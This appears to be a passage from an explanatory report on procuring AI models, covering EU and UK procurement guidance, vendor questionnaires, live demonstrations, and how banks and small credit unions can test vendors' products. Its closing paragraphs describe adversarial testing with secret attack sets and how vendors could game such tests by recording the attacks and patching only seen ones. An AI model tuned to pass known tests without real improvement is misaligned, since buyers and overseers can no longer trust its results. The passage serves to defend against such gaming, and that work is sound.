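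Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* finds the March 2025 update minor and says the accompanying commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* warns that even the light version of the clauses, meant for uses that aren't high-risk, may be excessive for uses such as marketing copy that staff will review. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* is more favourable and describes the clauses as a growing influence on private contracts.

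The UK note is weakest on proof, largely because its main subject is transparency about AI in procurement. Whittaker says in *Improving transparency of AI use in public procurement* that the note did not change the policy in the 2024 version. That version gave buyers optional questions about suppliers' use of AI to include "for information only", according to Procurement Pathway's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*. A newer note, from June 2026, covers AI but concerns national security and shaping markets.

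A private bank could sensibly combine the April rules on secret test data, GSA's trial period for new models and the EU's treatment of sales material. It could send the FactSheet first to start the discussion.

### Where the process fails

Vendors with good writers have an advantage on long questionnaires. If a bank sends 200 questions and gives each the same weight, a vendor can earn most of the points without submitting a single test report. The bank can cut the list to the claims it relies on, limit each answer to 150 words and give points only for attachments. A short list may miss a danger that the marketing doesn't mention, so it should include one open question, such as "What are the three worst failures your customers have reported?" Evaluators will also have to read the attachments, which takes longer than reading summaries.

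AI has made fluent answers even easier to write. Local Government Lawyer reports that UK guidance suggests public buyers plan for more bids and perhaps allow more time for checks. DLA Piper's *AI in public procurement* (2024) describes sample wording that requires suppliers to disclose whether they used AI to write a tender. Disclosure has limited value here because it does not show whether an answer is true. The bank learns more by inviting the finalists to repeat one of their own tests live, with an engineer present to answer questions. Three half-day sessions with four evaluators would take six working days of staff time and favour vendors that can easily send an engineer.

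If buyers also use AI to score bids, a person should at least confirm that each attachment exists and concerns the right product. An AI that gives polished text higher scores would bring back the problem the proof score was meant to solve. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no US federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to score bids.

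Small buyers often can't change a contract. A credit union with a $5,000 subscription has little hope of getting the vendor to agree to pay $50,000 per error, and the vendor may not answer its questions. It can still run a trial, pay monthly instead of signing for three years, and keep the assistant away from tasks where a wrong answer would be expensive. It would then lose the discount for a longer contract and some of the labour savings it hoped for, and sometimes the right decision is not to buy. Several small buyers could also share a test. If an outside tester charged $30,000, fifteen credit unions would pay $2,000 each, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a severe error.

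Vendors can prepare for a test if they know its contents. Even a secret set of attacks becomes less secret the first time the bank uses it, because the questions pass through the vendor's system and the vendor may record them. The April rules suggest considering a test environment on the government's own systems, which avoids this problem, but many vendors offer their assistants only as an online service. In that case, the bank can forbid the vendor to train or tune on test questions, run the test from ordinary user accounts, and replace a third of the attacks each time.

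Replacing 167 of 500 attacks, at 15 minutes each, would take about 42 hours. Replacing attacks also makes successive tests harder to compare, so the bank should report results for the old and new attacks separately. If the assistant blocks 99% of the old attacks and 90% of the new ones, the vendor may have fixed the assistant's responses to attacks it had seen without making it much harder to attack, or the new attacks may be harder. The bank can find out which by running the new attacks on the previous version, if that version is still available.
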